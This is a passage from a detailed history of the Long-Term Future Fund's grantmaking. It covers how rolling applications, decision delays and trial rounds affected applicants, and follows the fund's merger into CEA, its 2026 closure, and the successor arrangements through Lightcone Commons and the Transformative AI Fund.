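The switch doesn't seem to have brought in many more applications at first. They averaged 35 a month in the second half of 2021, barely more than the 32 implied by the March round, and didn't double until 2022. Some of that growth may be a delayed effect of the switch, as more people learned that they no longer had to wait for a round. One of the hopes for the switch was that it would attract people who would otherwise not have applied. Bergal called herself "definitely most responsible" for the increase, but she didn't separate the effect of rolling applications from that of her other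 decisions.

Habryka blamed the delays on a roughly fivefold rise in grant volume over one to two years, concentrated in the eight months before September 2023. The size is about right, since applications rose from 18 a month in 2020 to 90 in early 2023, but that rise took more than two years and most of it came before FTX collapsed. Rebecca thought the fund had had enough time to adapt its systems, and doubted that demand would fall, given growing interest in AI safety. Later figures support that doubt, since the LTFF still received 75 applications a month between May 2023 and March 2024.

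Decision times seem to depend more on the hours available per application than on the number of applications. The EAIF received 266 applications in nine and a half months, about 28 a month, yet its median decision time was close to the LTFF's. It had far fewer people to evaluate applications than the LTFF did. The switch to rolling applications affected evaluators' hours mainly by making part-time work harder to plan.

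Keeping the rounds would probably not have prevented the delays. If the same 878 applications had been split evenly across three rounds, each round would have had about 293. At three and a half hours per application, each round would have required over 1,000 hours of work in the 26 days between deadline and decision. Nine managers would each have had to work about 30 hours a week on top of their main jobs. Fewer people might have applied under rounds, but even with half as many applications, each manager would have needed about 15 hours a week, well above the 3 to 10 they generally worked.

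## The return to rounds, the fund's closure and its successor

### Arguments for and against rounds

In September 2023, while Carey and others were criticising the LTFF's delays, Bergal said she thought the fund should go back from rolling applications to rounds if it couldn't hire more full-time staff within a few months, above all a full-time chair. She was stepping down, and she said the decision wasn't hers.

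Bergal also raised a more radical option, in which managers would no longer have to spend a fixed number of hours on a queue of applications. They would instead make the grants that excited them in their own time, as "regrantors" did at Manifund. Gleave, for example, had left the LTFF but was a regrantor at Manifund. Bergal expected such a fund to miss many good applications submitted through the form, but thought its managers might find the work easier to sustain.

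Hepburn, whose organisation had run out of money while waiting for the LTFF, sketched a fund with fixed rounds for donors as well as applicants. Applications and donations would open on the same day and close 90 days later. The managers would then have a fixed budget and a fixed set of applications, which they would only need to rank. They would have no reason to turn down a good project in case a better one arrived the next week, or to hold one back in the hope of more donations. Hepburn wanted a decision date that was "embarrassingly achievable". Afterwards the fund would publish how much applicants had asked for and how much it had granted. Applicants rejected for lack of money could then see that this was the reason, and might help to raise more.

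This plan would have prevented the delay of summer 2023, when the LTFF kept applications on hold because it didn't know how much money was coming. But it wouldn't have made the fund fast, because someone who applied on the first day would have waited 90 days before the managers had all the applications to compare.

Hepburn thought deadlines were good for applicants too, because many people put off applying and some never do. Hepburn had probably applied to the SFF more often than to the LTFF, mostly because the SFF had deadlines. A rejection is also easier to understand when everyone competed in the same round. Under rolling applications, a grant made a year earlier may look weaker than a project the fund has just rejected, because the funding bar was lower then. Another commenter agreed that EA Funds should have gone back to rounds once money was no longer plentiful.

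A fund manager, almost certainly Habryka, objected that a good share of the LTFF's most valuable grants needed very quick answers, and that some applications took far longer to evaluate than others. With rounds, easy cases wait much longer than necessary, and managers have to reject promising applications they can't finish investigating in time. In the September 2023 session with Linch Zhang and colleagues, Parikh had also described always-open applications as an attempt to be more flexible than funds with rounds.

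A fund can carry difficult cases over to the next round, though those applicants then wait several more months. Giving quick answers to applicants who need them is harder. If managers approve the easy or urgent applications early, they spend part of the budget before seeing the whole pool, and lose some of the comparison that makes rounds attractive.

### Separate services for urgent requests

Hepburn wanted separate funders to serve people who need money quickly. Hepburn argued that if one form has to cover every kind of request, the fund can't tell any applicant what to expect in enough detail to be useful. A new fund with rounds could decline urgent requests.

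Lightspeed Grants had tried in 2023 to serve both applicants who could wait for a funding round and those who couldn't. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (Habryka, 2023) offered $5 million in a round that took applications for 30 days, with answers in 30 to 60 days. Applicants who needed an answer sooner could opt in to "venture grants", explain the urgency and hear within 14 days. Venture evaluators could fund those applications before the round finished.

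By Habryka's count, the round drew about 600 requests totalling around $150 million, and he later said it had given out about $10 million. The main decisions were still delayed because the funders first had to settle how much to give and which evaluators to follow. One of the organisers, apparently Habryka, had allowed about a week for this but later expected it to take three, partly because it was hard to get time with Jaan Tallinn, the main funder. In a round, a delay like this holds up every applicant who hasn't had an early answer.

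Running Lightspeed was also expensive. Its five evaluators received honorariums of $20,000, and Lightcone's staff spent about eight months of work on it. Habryka thought continuing would cost around $500,000 a year. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for this kind of work, and that giving away millions of dollars didn't combine well with being sued by FTX.

The SFF's speculation grants rely on the same idea. Many people each have a budget and can approve a grant alone. Habryka called speculation grants and Lightspeed's venture grants by far the fastest way to decide on grants that he knew of, and recommended speculation grants to anyone in a hurry. His team helped develop the SFF's software, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but the claim is plausible because one person can decide faster than a committee.

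Speculation grants also served as a filter for the SFF's main rounds. Applicants generally needed one to get full consideration, although the SFF's evaluators could make exceptions. People whose work none of the grantors knew or liked could therefore have trouble getting funded through the slow main rounds as well as through the fast speculation grants. In 2026 the SFF also combined a rolling application form with themed rounds, each of which required a supplementary form.

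### The LTFF's trial round in early 2025

The LTFF announced its own return to rounds on 20 December 2024, fifteen months after Bergal's comment. In *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, Zhang, Parikh and Habryka called it a trial. They hoped rounds would let them reset the funding bar while the supply of money was changing quickly, show donors more clearly what their contributions achieved, give applicants predictable response times, and make better use of the managers' limited attention. They thought good projects had multiplied over the past year while much of the available funding had shrunk or become less flexible.

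Applications were due by 15 February 2025 and decisions by 31 March, and most of the money was to be paid out by the end of April. The form stayed open after the deadline, but the managers would leave late applications for the next round, probably a few months afterwards. Applicants who needed a quicker answer could use a fast track with a substantially higher bar.

This schedule was less good for people already in the queue. The managers aimed to contact all of them before 1 February and to fund the highest priorities quickly, but expected to defer most of the promising applications to the round. Under this plan, a weak application could get an answer sooner than a promising one. Someone who was waiting on 20 December and agreed to be deferred might not get a decision until 31 March, 101 days later.

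A link in the announcement led to a missing page. After it was fixed, another reader reported the same error and asked whether there was another fast-track form. According to the application page at one point, neither the LTFF nor the EAIF could make grants ending after 31 August 2025, which would have left four months for a project funded at the end of April. A commenter asked whether the limit applied to the whole round. On 14 February Gooen quoted it for the EAIF alone, so the LTFF may have dropped it by then.

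*Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round (closing on Saturday)* (2025) said the managers would probably still consider applications submitted a few days late, unless there were too many. When someone asked about the next round, Parikh replied on 15 February that he wasn't sure, "but probably sometime next quarter". This was a weakness in the trial, because people who missed the first deadline had no rolling target and no date for the next round.

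The fund doesn't seem to have published how many people applied, whether it met the 31 March date, or what the managers concluded. It also doesn't seem to have announced a second round or a return to rolling decisions. EA Funds' next major post, at the end of April, described applications as arriving and being evaluated continuously, and didn't mention an upcoming round. This suggests the trial had lapsed, but the post covered four funds and may have left out the LTFF's own arrangements.

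### The merger and the two-month pause

*EA Funds and CEA are merging* (Parikh, Robinson and Howie, 2025) announced that EA Funds would rejoin CEA, with a target date of 1 July 2025. Effective Ventures, the legal parent of both, was winding down, and EA Funds and CEA had decided to leave it as one organisation. Zachary Robinson was CEA's chief executive and Oscar Howie its chief of staff.

Parikh and colleagues argued for the merger partly on grounds of reliability. EA Funds handled more than $10 million a year under complicated rules in several countries, with only two full-time employees. CEA was building up its own finance, legal and operations staff, who could take over the checks on each grant. Parikh and colleagues also wanted to explore hiring more full-time grantmakers and making the process more efficient for applicants. They acknowledged that the merger would take up CEA's attention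 and concentrate more decisions in one organisation.

At first, though, it made some people wait longer. Effective Ventures and CEA would process no new grant recommendations from 1 June to 31 July, and requests submitted after 9 May would wait until at least 1 August. A person who applied on 10 May had to wait at least 83 days for processing to start, almost four times Vollmer's 21-day target. Managers could still evaluate applications during the pause, so a few applicants may have heard informally before then.

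EA Funds announced the pause nine days before the cut-off, so applicants could plan for it. By Hepburn's standard, that was better than an optimistic estimate followed by silence, although EA Funds gave only the earliest date, "at least 1 August".

Parikh and colleagues also wrote that they would consider renaming a fund if its staff or way of working changed significantly. They thought this was most likely to happen to the LTFF.

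### Why the LTFF closed

On 11 August 2026, Parikh announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and the other fund managers were stepping back and that the LTFF would close. By EA Funds' count, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. Parikh gave his own reasons, warning that other managers might disagree with parts of them, and did not mention slow decisions.

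One reason was that AI safety had gained other funders. Few others made grants in the field when the LTFF started, but by 2026 several ran large programmes for technical research, career changes, policy and field-building. Staff at AI companies were also expected to give billions of dollars to charity. The managers had other work that they thought might do more good, and Habryka had just started a new funding platform, Lightcone Commons.

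Parikh also described legal difficulties. Some of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risks for CEA. He ended up considering only grants that CEA could handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but didn't want to work that way.

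He also wrote that although small grants benefit from dedicated staff, people who only make grants spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, and so find it hard to develop the detailed views needed to back an unpopular idea. The LTFF had relied on people who did such work and evaluated grants part-time, both by choice and because hiring was difficult.

EA Funds could have given the LTFF's name to a new team, but Parikh thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and that their successors should earn their own reputation. EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) the same day.

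### The remaining money and Lightcone Commons

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Parikh planned to give TAIF a seed grant of roughly $0.9 million and to spend the other $2.8 million on existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, put the LTFF's contribution to that round at about $2 million, which would leave around $0.8 million for the fund's ordinary application process.

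People with a pending LTFF application didn't have to reapply. If they had agreed to share it with other funders, EA Funds passed it to Lightcone Commons, and the LTFF's managers kept considering it as well. They might also pass it to TAIF if it was promising. Parikh promised that everyone would hear back "either way" but gave no date.

Habryka was therefore both a manager of the closing fund and the head of the platform receiving most of its money. Lightcone waived its usual 5 percent fee, worth about $100,000 on a $2 million contribution. A commenter supported the transfer but said fees were a smaller concern than personal ties, since in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

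Lightcone Commons accepts applications on any day but makes its main decisions in rounds about three months apart. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them. Funders choose which evaluators to follow, or rank projects themselves, and share the cost of projects that several of them want. Suppose one funder has $1 million and another has $3 million. Both want to give a project its first $100,000, and the second would fund it up to $150,000. The first funder pays $25,000, and the second pays $75,000 plus the remaining $50,000.

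This method needs a common date, because each funder's share depends on everyone else's budgets and rankings. If one funder changes an allocation, the others can respond, and the round ends only when all of them approve. Lightspeed's decisions had stalled at this stage. Habryka said he would arrange a compromise or remove a funder if the changes kept repeating without agreement.

The first deadline was 22 August 2026, and recommendations were due by 22 October. Anyone who applied after the deadline could expect an answer around 22 January 2027. The table compares the waits implied by the published dates.

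| System | Applied on the deadline | Applied the day after |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF rounds on the 2021–2022 schedule | 26 days | 123 to 151 days |
| LTFF trial round, 2025 | 44 days | no date given |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | 61 days | 152 days |

For someone who just misses the deadline, the new platform is no quicker than the system the LTFF abandoned in 2021. If applications arrived evenly between the first two deadlines, the average wait would be about 107 days, compared with about 82 under the LTFF's old schedule, because the two months of evaluation outweigh the time saved by more frequent rounds.

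Lightcone Commons also has a faster route through "direct grantors", who can make grants on their own from a budget that a funder gives them. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $40,000, $10,000 of the award repays the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $30,000. If the round awards the project nothing, the grantor doesn't get the $10,000 back. Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round, but wanted most successful applicants in later rounds to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks. This gives urgent cases a quick route and resembles the voluntary regranting that Bergal had suggested in 2023.

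The platform is much larger than the LTFF was. Habryka expected it to receive $15–25 million in the first round, and perhaps similar amounts every three months, from funders including Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. Lightcone doesn't seem to have published any results, so it's unclear whether the recommendations came out by 22 October.

### The Transformative AI Fund

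TAIF kept rolling applications but changed the staffing. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes it as always open to applications, with a full-time team and grants typically between $10,000 and $150,000. Lowe Lundin, who had led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, became its head, and Parikh stayed on as an adviser. Lundin's case for rolling applications was much like the one from 2021. He wrote that opportunities rarely arrive on schedule and that people who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a safer job.

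The new fund meets the condition that Bergal set in 2023, but it may not have many more hours than the LTFF had. At launch, EA Funds was hiring one full-time officer to work with Lundin and expected that person to spend more than 80 percent of their time on grantmaking. If both spent 80 percent of a 40-hour week on it, they would have 64 hours a week. Habryka's estimate for the LTFF in 2023 was about 60. The advantage would be that neither Lundin nor the officer has another job that comes first, so the hours should be steadier and someone should be clearly responsible for each deadline.

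The legal checks may remain slow, since TAIF belongs to CEA and considers the same kinds of unusual grants. Parikh wrote that EA Funds and CEA were working on a smoother process for them.

Lundin called quick and reliable answers one of the fund's top priorities, but did not repeat the 21-day promise. He refused to give a number before the team could "stand behind" it, and warned that responses would be slower in the first few months. He asked readers to judge the fund by its quarterly reports, which would include figures on its performance, with the first due before the end of 2026. As of early December, the first report doesn't seem to be out. Giving What We Can's donor page, *Effective Altruism Funds*, lists TAIF as a fund donors can support but doesn't recommend it, because the organisation hasn't evaluated it yet.
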